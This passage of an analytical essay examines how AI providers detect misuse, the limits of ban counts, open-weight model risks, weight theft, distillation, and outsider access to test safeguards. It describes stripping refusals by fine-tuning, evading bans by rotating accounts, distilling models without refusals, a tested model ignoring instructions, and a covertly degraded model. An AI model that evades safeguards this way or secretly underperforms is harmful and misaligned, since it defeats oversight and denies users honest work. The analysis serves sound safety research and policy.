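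The October report concerns an operation with more impact, a Russian campaign in Latin America. OpenAI rated it Category Five, its highest rating so far, because politicians in several countries had probably responded to it. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told KJZZ that this shortcut helped get them caught. More careful operators could avoid that risk by writing their own reports.

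Those reports also show why even a provider's own records need checking. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* reports that the operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for. OpenAI could not corroborate all their claims.

### Detection that works, but often late

Outside evidence supports the claim that these companies find real attackers. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts whose activity overlapped with groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity were already tracking. At least once, someone reportedly used the same e-mail address to register a ChatGPT account and to send phishing messages. Evidence from another OpenAI case overlapped with a report by the security firm Trellix. Such overlap shows that a group exists and what it does elsewhere, but not how quickly or reliably the provider detected it.

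How far an operation gets before a provider stops it varies enormously, as other cases from Anthropic's September report show:

| Operation | What led Anthropic to it | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|
| Platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf | Not stated | Pilot stage |
| Political posts in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | One platform, no real audience |
| Pro-Russian radio content in the Central African Republic | Tip from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates Russian influence | Daily broadcasts |
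| Fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | Own investigation | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 sites |
| One activist's attacks on European political organisations | Not stated | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Dating apps with AI personas posing as people | Not stated | At least 25,000 users in two weeks |

Anthropic says it disrupted the French agency's operation early, before the sites had built a real audience, but Claude had already helped produce thousands of articles. Stopping an influence operation before anyone reads its output can still prevent most of the harm, and a model's provider may see a campaign while its operators are still preparing it. In a break-in, however, the harm may be complete once the attacker has copied the data.

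It is also unclear how often bans work. The person behind a fake-news operation in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that returned and used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) confirms that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. "Disrupted" therefore often means that a company closed the accounts it knew about, and the operation may have continued elsewhere.

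### What the number of bans can't show

The nearest thing to a total comes from a separate study, in which Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified them. If $M$ accounts misuse a service and the provider detects a share $d$ of them, the number of bans is

$$B = M d.$$

The 832 accounts that Anthropic caught could be 80% of those involved in misuse, or 10%. A higher count next year could reflect more misuse or better detection.

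Percentages among banned accounts have a similar problem. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of the 832 accounts had used AI for offensive tools such as malware. But if only half of all misusers made such tools and Anthropic were twice as likely to catch them as other misusers, toolmakers would still be two thirds of the banned accounts.

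Anthropic's biological chapter comes closer to giving a total against which the five published cases can be compared. The company examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for misuse. The count leaves out anyone whose connection to such an institution Anthropic didn't recognise.

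### Criticism and the developers' replies

The reports have become longer and more specific since 2024, but Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about how little developers disclose still holds for detection rates. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic called its safety measures "generally effective," which means little without a detection rate.

The companies also choose which cases to publish, and they have commercial interests. In *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, Ortutay (2026) mentions that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public in the autumn and that its report appeared two days after a researcher announced his resignation over safety concerns. OpenAI's June report covered a campaign against data centres, on which its business depends, and false claims about OpenAI itself. This doesn't make the cases untrue, but a company has little reason to publish those in which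 it failed badly. One exception is Anthropic's account of the chikungunya platform, in which the company admits that the operator came back.

Anthropic replies that it has a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse, and that publishing helps other developers recognise similar patterns. The Kenyan case supports this, because Anthropic found the operation after OpenAI shared a tip about people who had returned to its own platform. Anthropic also passed evidence about the dating apps to Apple, Google and the AI companies whose models the operators had used. OpenAI informed authorities about both operations in its October report, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. These disclosures are useful even if the detection rate is unknown, since a security team can block a malicious domain without knowing how many others the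 provider missed.

Attacks that never happened are harder to measure. Google reported the first case it had found of an attacker using an exploit, probably developed with AI's help, for a previously unknown software flaw. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google says only that its discovery "may have" prevented this.

Anthropic withheld names, countries and technical details from the biological cases because the people involved are working scientists and it doesn't claim that they intended harm. According to *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026), Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that users rarely ask outright for a biological weapon and that the danger comes from gradual, specialised help. Protecting these scientists is a good reason not to name them, but readers then have to trust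 Anthropic's judgement of how dangerous the work was.

### Figures that would measure the safeguards

A report could protect individuals and still include the following totals, broken down by model and area of harm:

- The number of active accounts and conversations that the provider monitored, and how much traffic it could not review because it kept no records.
- The number of accounts flagged, investigated and banned, and how many bans the provider reversed after an appeal.
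- What first raised each alarm: a classifier, a pattern in the account's activity, an investigator or an outside tip.
- The time from the first harmful request to the first flag and to the ban, with the slowest cases as well as the median.
- The number of harmful requests the model answered before the ban. If an attacker makes 50 a day and the safeguards block 90%, a ban after one day leaves five answers and a ban after three weeks leaves 105, yet each counts as one disruption.
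- The share of banned actors known to have returned within three months, and how long the provider took to find them again.
- An estimate of the misuse that the provider missed, with the method behind it.

The last figure is the hardest to obtain, but a provider could estimate it by comparing two independent ways of finding misuse. Suppose that automated monitoring finds 400 misusers, that investigators working without its flags find 100, and that 40 are on both lists. Monitoring has then found 40% of the investigators' cases. If it finds the same share of all misusers, the total is about

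$$\frac{400 \times 100}{40} = 1{,}000.$$

The two methods together found 460 misusers, so they missed about 540. The true number missed would probably be higher, because both methods easily find careless misusers, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The provider can also check its monitoring against outside tips. If it had already flagged only five of 20 operations that outsiders reported, its monitoring probably misses a large share of similar ones.

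## Open-weight, stolen and copied models

A provider can monitor and close accounts only on its own service. Someone who has a copy of a model's weights doesn't need an account and can run the model without a classifier or log. This is the largest concession that supporters of external safeguards have to make. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) points out that publishing the weights is irreversible. The developer can no longer ban users of the copies, repair the copies' safeguards or withdraw the model.

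A provider can lose control of a model's abilities through publication, theft or distillation, in which someone trains another model on that model's answers. Publication gives everyone the whole model and theft gives it to the thief, while distillation gives a competitor only some of its abilities.

### Testing an altered model before release

Attackers can alter an open-weight model before they use it. Developers who published weights used to estimate the danger by reporting how often the finished model refused harmful requests, which doesn't account for such changes. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers made gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could and measured the result before the company published the model in August 2025.

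OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with skilled staff and at least a million dollars for computing, who could train an existing model further but could not build an equally good one from scratch. They then did the further training themselves, using OpenAI's best methods. One altered version refused almost no requests and was as capable as the original. They trained others to be as good as possible at biology or hacking.

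OpenAI compared altered versions of its open-weight model gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models and with o3, a closed model it had rated below "High" in biology and cybersecurity. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. On OpenAI's biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Most of the improvement came from the loss of refusals and from web browsing.

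Training gpt-oss on 264 hacking challenges made little difference to its hacking ability. The altered model's score on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error of the original's, and no model, including o3, completed a simulated network attack without hints. The original had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not raise its score. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early. These results were reassuring about gpt-oss, but newer models are much better at long tasks of this kind.

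OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked before release. The first was whether attackers could bring the model up to High. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that attackers could not. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored as well or nearly as well.

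The comparison with other open models was cautious, because OpenAI altered only its own model and tested the others as they were. The worst-case estimate is less cautious, since Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used limited training data and simple tools, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring material OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

They did find some evidence against that last possibility. OpenAI had removed about half of several biology-related datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been reduced this way. Wallace and colleagues infer that an attacker may not quickly gain much by training the model on the removed data. The result also suggests that halving the data didn't protect much. O'Brien and colleagues filtered far more strictly, so this result doesn't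 contradict theirs.

Comparing each release only with existing open models can also miss small increases that add up. If ten successive releases each improve on the best open model by three points, no single step is dramatic, but together they add 30 points. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and therefore recommend judging a model's absolute danger as well as what it adds.

### What testers found in the open models of 2026

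Government institutes have since tested much stronger open models. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers a Chinese model that was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but never refused in ten tasks that involved building an exploit with no stated bad purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI compared it with.

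CAISI ran the American models with their external safeguards on, so the comparison shows what customers would encounter, but not how well each company trained its model to refuse. CAISI adds that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist jailbreaks well.

In July, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its planned open-weight release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten tries, and its safeguards didn't prevent the attempts.

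The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gives it initial access. A year earlier, OpenAI could not get gpt-oss to complete even its easier network simulations without hints.

Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, was more careful with its successor, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August the company announced a two-week delay before publishing the new model's weights, citing its hacking ability. It gave selected security partners access first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told the journalists Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for such a delay.

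Z.ai also said that it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks. Only the training stays with the model when someone downloads the weights, and it doesn't seem to have hindered skilled testers much. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular gave the published model 13 multistage attack scenarios. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3's ability to write exploits to be more than twice its predecessor's.

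Tests of this kind can overstate a model's ability. Irregular also asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. The model repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when told not to. A provider could monitor its own service for such disobedience, but monitoring a downloaded model is up to whoever runs it. Irregular advises them to watch the model's reasoning as well as its actions.

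### Theft of the weights

Developers keep their most dangerous models closed, so a thief could get abilities that no open model has. RAND, an American research organisation, published an influential analysis of this risk in 2024, *Securing AI Model Weights*. It identified 38 ways to attack and defined five security levels by the kind of attacker that each should stop:

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
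|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who put limited effort into any one target |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard in May 2025, aimed mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers. One of its measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters takes under three hours to copy at 100 megabytes per second. At one megabyte per second it takes more than 11 days, which gives the company much longer to notice. An insider who can raise the limit would defeat this measure. Anthropic concedes that a determined state might steal Mythos 5's weights, so it doesn't claim the highest level of protection.

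The best-known confirmed losses of model weights were leaks by people with legitimate access. In 2023, Meta's first Llama model spread online about a week after the company offered it to approved researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. There seems to be no public confirmation that anyone has stolen the weights of a leading closed model. This is only weak evidence that nobody has, because a successful thief would keep quiet and the developer might not notice.

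A state that steals a model can run it without classifiers, but it has little reason to share it with ordinary criminals. The provider's safeguards would therefore still hinder most of the people they were meant to stop. But if the thief published the weights, everyone would have permanent access to the model. Supporters of external safeguards are right that weight security complements those safeguards.

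### Copying a model through its answers

Someone can distill a model with only ordinary access to a service, without seeing the original weights. The training can use the same formula as supervised fine-tuning, with the original model's answers as the desired outputs.

A copy trained on a model's answers doesn't come with the provider's external safeguards, and it learns the original model's refusals only if the copier includes them in the training data. The copier can leave refusals out and ask only questions the provider allows. Each answer may be harmless code, but a model trained on millions of them may also get better at hacking.

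In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which a busy programmer could produce legitimately, so a provider has to link the accounts to recognise the copying. If each answer had 1,000 tokens and cost $20 per million tokens, all 16 million would cost about $320,000, which isn't much of a deterrent to a company that develops large models.

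The one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model in Anthropic's September report shows that copiers also target its strongest models.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much of an open model's ability comes from copying. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected GLM-5.2 of being an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai didn't respond to Axios, and the claim is unproven. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trails the American models by so much on the hardest hacking tasks. This is plausible because a model trained on ordinary answers may learn little about tasks that rarely appear in them.

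If distillation helps open models catch up, a provider that detects it early can delay others from getting the same abilities without its safeguards. Classifiers against distillation, such as those on Fable, can therefore also keep the provider's other safeguards useful for longer.

### How long the safeguards buy

The time open-weight models take to match closed ones sets a rough limit on how long safeguards can keep an ability from attackers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones on average. For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch took the best open model available and used an index that combines many benchmarks to find the latest date on which the best closed model had not been clearly better.

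The result depends on what "clearly better" means. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of simulations that accounted for uncertainty in the scores. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag was six months. Epoch warns that its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

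AISI measured hacking ability separately and found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. In simulated network attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. For open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, takes this as a sign that the gap between models whose use a company can control and openly available ones is shrinking. Anthropic sells closed models, but AISI's measurements support his point.

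Estimates for GLM-5.3 still fall within the same range. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, put it about four months behind the leading American systems in hacking, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch's later estimate of six to seven months. The difference probably reflects the choice of tests more than any change in the model.

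For hacking, guarding a closed model appears to delay attackers' access to similar abilities by about four to seven months, as long as nobody steals the weights. Higher running costs wouldn't add much to that delay. In AISI's tests, a long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. There is no comparable estimate for biological weapons, and AISI says its results don't support any conclusions about other abilities.

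The value of a safeguard doesn't fall all at once at the end of this period. Suppose that 100 people attempt an attack each year and that each succeeds with probability $p_o$ using the best open model, or $p_1$ using a closed model without safeguards. If a share $s$ of them get past the closed model's safeguards and the rest use the open model, the number of attacks the safeguards prevent is

$$100\,(p_1-p_o)(1-s).$$

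The table continues the earlier invented example, in which an attacker using an unguarded closed model has a 5% chance of success and 13.5% of attackers persist until they get past the safeguards.

| Chance of success with the best open model | Successful attacks with the closed model guarded | Attacks the safeguards prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (no better than without a model) | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 3% | 3.3 | 1.7 |
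| 5% | 5.0 | 0 |

The safeguards work equally well in every row, but they prevent fewer attacks as the open model improves, and the total number of attacks rises. Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks is similar in that it measures a jailbreak against the tools already available.

Closed models improve too, so the gap between them and open models doesn't have to close. A provider may always have abilities worth guarding, even if it can guard each one for only a few months. If progress accelerates while the lag stays the same, the gap in ability will grow.

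### What a few months are worth

Supporters of external safeguards reply that a few months can be very useful to defenders. For example, Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, which gave Glasswing partners time to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers had similar help.

How much the time is worth depends on how quickly people install the fixes. Suppose that a fix is ready on the day the closed model comes out, and that the time organisations take to install it follows an exponential distribution with an average of three months. After four months,

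$$e^{-4/3}\approx 26\%$$

of them would still be vulnerable, and after seven months about 10%. Three more months would therefore protect another 16% or so of organisations. Many would be unprotected in either case, and some old equipment never receives a fix.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied Firefox security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working exploits for six releases at about $1,000 each. To solve this, browser makers would have to deliver updates sooner after publishing the code. A longer lag between open and closed models wouldn't solve it, because attackers already have GLM-5.3.

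Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, considers this overstated, saying that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware group can.

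Both points are reasonable, but they apply to different defenders. A software company with its own security team can make good use of an open model, while a small hospital may have nobody to run one. In biology, even a well-prepared defender can do little in four months, because vaccines normally take much longer to develop and distribute than software takes to install.

### Whether the best model matters most

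Another reply is that open-weight models that have caught up with last winter's closed models are still behind this summer's. In the test of Kimi K3, the institutes measured how far each model could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. The best closed models managed to run code of their choice in about 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did. An attacker who needs to run their own code would therefore gain a lot from a closed model.

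Epoch AI likewise found that Claude Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits. AISI cautions that open developers' lag of four to seven months behind earlier models doesn't show whether they can match that advance, or GPT-5.5's, as quickly.

The evidence since then is mixed. In Anthropic's tests, reported by The Straits Times, GLM-5.3 developed working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. Anthropic first gave customers access to a Mythos model in April, so on this measure its lead had almost disappeared within about five months. But in a separate Irregular assessment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 scenarios, compared with GLM-5.3's 3 of 13. The scenarios weren't identical, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

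Many attackers also don't need the best model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a comparison published in November by the Israeli firm A Security. The firm planted flaws in new web applications so that no model could have seen them in training. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws, more than any of the five closed models tested. It cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, while the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85. GLM-5.3 was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs.

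This is one vendor's test with its own attack software, the cost figures leave out part of the work, and none of the closed models came from Anthropic. Still, it suggests that safeguards on closed models may already give little protection against attacks on ordinary web applications, though they could still matter a great deal for browsers and other well-defended software. A provider can therefore concentrate its strictest classifiers on work that open models can't yet do, since blocking the rest mainly inconveniences honest customers.

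### Defences that don't depend on the model

External safeguards are weak outside the provider's service, but deeper safety training is not necessarily a better use of effort, because fine-tuning can still cheaply undo even the most durable training methods. However, better training might one day protect downloaded copies, which a provider's classifiers never can, so research on it is most valuable to developers who intend to publish their weights.

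For now, defences outside the model have to deal with whatever open models make possible. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach OpenAI's High level if progress continues, and call for more investment in society's resilience to biological, cyber and other threats. AISI repeats the advice of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to invest in basic security and AI-assisted defence. Narayanan and Kapoor propose measures such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Like the other defences, screening works regardless of the model, because a laboratory can refuse a dangerous order without knowing which model the customer used, or whether the customer used one at all.

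These defences are expensive, and many of the organisations that need them, such as hospitals and water companies, have no influence over which models developers publish. Papadatos would therefore prefer developers not to publish models with dangerous abilities. But that would also withhold benefits. AISI mentions that organisations can run open models without sending data to a provider, adapt them to particular tasks and rely on a version that no company can change or withdraw. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

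Government rules don't yet address this problem well. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models for cyber risk covers certain closed models but reportedly not open ones. It therefore applies mostly to developers who can still monitor their users and withdraw a model.

### What would change the balance

Open developers could lengthen the period of protection by delaying the release of weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. If every developer of a leading open model waited four months after finishing it, and gave defenders access in the meantime, open models' lag in hacking would rise from 4–7 months to about 8–11 months. But a single developer that refused to wait could shorten it again. Better detection of distillation might also slow open developers, though nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much they depend on distillation.

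A release test like OpenAI's would be more useful if the developer committed in advance to a limit on absolute danger and if outsiders also altered the model. Wallace and colleagues considered only an attacker who spends millions, and their training data contained no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. An independent team with better data might have found more. If an altered model crossed the limit, the developer could keep the weights private and offer the model as a hosted service with external safeguards.

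The case for guarding a closed model would be much weaker if open models matched it as soon as it was released. Defenders would have no head start, and a vetted customer would get little that a criminal couldn't download. A provider would still have reasons to monitor its service, such as catching stolen accounts and stopping its own agents from doing harm. But blocking an ability that anyone could get elsewhere would hinder honest users more than attackers, and the provider would do better to put that effort into helping defenders.

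## Why outsiders can rarely study production safeguards

Publishing a model's weights ends the developer's control over it but lets anyone examine it. Nobody outside a company can examine its production safeguards, the ones that protect its live service, in the same way. Most figures on how well classifiers and monitoring work therefore come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each describing its own systems. Expanding research on external safeguards would require something outsiders can study, since most researchers don't work for these companies.

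### What an outside tester can observe

An outsider who sends a harmful request to a hosted model often learns only whether an answer came back. As Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, point out, it is hard to tell whether a filter caught the request, the model declined it or the user interface cut off the reply. This makes it difficult to compare safety training with external safeguards. Suppose that 1% of harmful requests get an answer. In the earlier notation, with $t$ for the share that training stops and $e$ for the share of the rest that external safeguards stop,

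$$(1-t)(1-e)=0.01.$$

Many pairs of values fit this result. The last column of the table shows what would happen if a customer's fine-tuning removed the refusals but the external safeguards kept working as before.

| Stopped by training ($t$) | Stopped by external safeguards ($e$) | Answered now | Answered after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0% | 1% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 1% | 10% |
| 0% | 99% | 1% | 1% |

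The provider can tell these cases apart by switching off one layer at a time, but an outsider normally can't. When Anthropic and OpenAI evaluated each other's models in 2025, both relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. That made sense for studying the models, but it meant that even these competitors didn't test the complete system.

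Safeguards can also change during an experiment. In April 2026, a security researcher tried to resume several exploit-development sessions in Claude Code and got the same error every time. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that others soon had the same problem, and that even a simple follow-up message could fail because of something earlier in the conversation. Anthropic acknowledged on its help page that new protections might flag legitimate work. If an attack succeeds 20% of the time before such a change and 4% after it, a study that makes half its attempts in each period will report 12%, which is not the success rate against either version of the safeguards.

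Outsiders also have little real misuse to study beyond the selected cases that developers such as Anthropic publish. An academic who wants to train a monitor has to invent examples of misuse, which may be easier to detect than real ones.

Many researchers therefore build substitutes for production safeguards. Youstra and colleagues tested their monitors on fine-tuned copies of Llama, and Astroware based HaloGuard on the method that Anthropic had published. A substitute can show that an idea works, but its error rates may not carry over to a service with different training data, thresholds and customers. Davies and colleagues avoided this problem by attacking OpenAI's live fine-tuning service. Since OpenAI has closed that service to new users, few others can repeat the experiment.

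### The hidden limits on Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a paragraph in the 319-page system card described a safeguard that users wouldn't see, unlike the fallbacks for cybersecurity and biology. If Fable detected cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, Anthropic would make its answers less useful without saying so. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It wanted to avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms.

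Critics objected to both the secrecy and the restriction. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that safety concerns are an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for the same kind of work. Anthropic apologised the day after the release and promised to make the safeguard visible.

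*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation of a real tradeoff between visible and invisible safeguards. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives. The company warned that the visible version might wrongly flag more requests at first.

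Secrecy helps against attackers who learn from each refusal, and Anthropic runs Claude's self-assessment silently for the same reason. But self-assessment doesn't change the answer, whereas the hidden limit would have given some honest users worse work without their knowledge, so they could not have reported a false positive or tried another model.

Outsiders would also have had trouble measuring the limit. Suppose the full model solves 70% of a set of programming tasks and the limited one 60%. A tester would need about 350 tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also need an unrestricted version, which the public didn't have. The critics knew about the limit because Anthropic had disclosed it.

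### Terms of use and closed accounts

Testing a safeguard usually means trying to get past it, which the terms of most large services forbade when Longpre and colleagues reviewed them in 2024. They knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney gave no warning or justification when it repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated whether its image generator plagiarised existing images. Longpre and colleagues relied partly on their own and their colleagues' experience, and they acknowledge that this evidence leaves out people who avoided such research for fear of the consequences.

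The best-documented ban of 2026 concerns a security researcher who wasn't studying the provider's safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio*, a reverse engineer known as log4j used OpenAI's tools to examine a Samsung television's software and reported that it collected extensive data about viewers. OpenAI disabled the account on October 23, about two days after the first posts. CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"* reports that the company's email gave only the label "Cyber Abuse" and a button for appeals.

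log4j denies having used the tools to find or exploit vulnerabilities, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed what triggered the ban. An OpenAI engineer, Tarun Gogineni, said that nobody should lose an account simply for reverse-engineering a device. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*, he described the restrictions as largely accidental and said that OpenAI was fixing the problem.

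In *How an erroneous ban led me to discover a thriving ecosystem*, another user, chasepd, describes losing access to all of Anthropic's services over security work they consider legitimate. Almost two months after appealing, they had received only an automated message. The post is undated and gives only chasepd's account.

Anthropic publishes some totals for bans and appeals. It banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. In the previous six months, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to 11%, which could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it reviewed appeals more generously. In both periods there were only about 3.5% as many appeals as bans, so the figures can't show how many other bans were wrong. They also don't show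 how many of the banned users were researchers.

Researchers may also have reason to fear the government. After the June dispute over Fable, the Trump administration attacked the security researcher whom Anthropic had asked to assess Amazon's findings, calling her a "radical Democrat". Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) describes a broader concern that the government was creating unwritten rules for AI security research.

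### What a safe harbour would protect

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two commitments to researchers who act in good faith. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who follow its disclosure policy. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, respect users' privacy and keep sensitive details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would try not to suspend these researchers' accounts and would reinstate any it suspended by mistake.

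A criminal can claim to be a researcher. In a lawsuit, a court can examine the person's conduct afterwards. For account access, Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for misuse of the keys they hand out. This seems workable for most subjects. For biological weapons, where a single harmful answer may matter, a provider could reasonably also limit what the researcher receives, for example by reporting that an attack worked without showing the full answer.

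More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for such protection in March 2024, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). OpenAI extended its own safe harbour to research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal, though the scope remained somewhat unclear. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if somebody else brings a claim. HackerOne says it covers attempts to bypass a model's safety measures, but adoption is voluntary. The announcement doesn't name any AI developer that has adopted it or mention protection from account suspensions.

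Many companies don't yet invite reports of AI vulnerabilities. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. It found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly addressed AI security. Model extraction was in scope in 90% of cases and jailbreaking in 27%. A researcher who finds a way past a classifier may therefore have nowhere to send the result, or no prospect of payment.

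Where channels for reporting flaws exist, they are hard to use. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems. Only three let the reporter stay anonymous, and recipients don't normally pass reports on to other affected companies. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models has to find and complete up to five different forms. With contributions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, Longpre and colleagues built an open-source system that can send one standard report to several recipients.

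A safe harbour would solve only part of the access problem. It would let outsiders attack a service without losing their accounts, but they still couldn't see the thresholds, the logs or which layer had stopped a request.

### Who chooses the tester and who controls publication

The existing routes to access differ mainly in how much the company decides:

| Route | Who chooses the tester | Who controls publication |
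|---|---|---|
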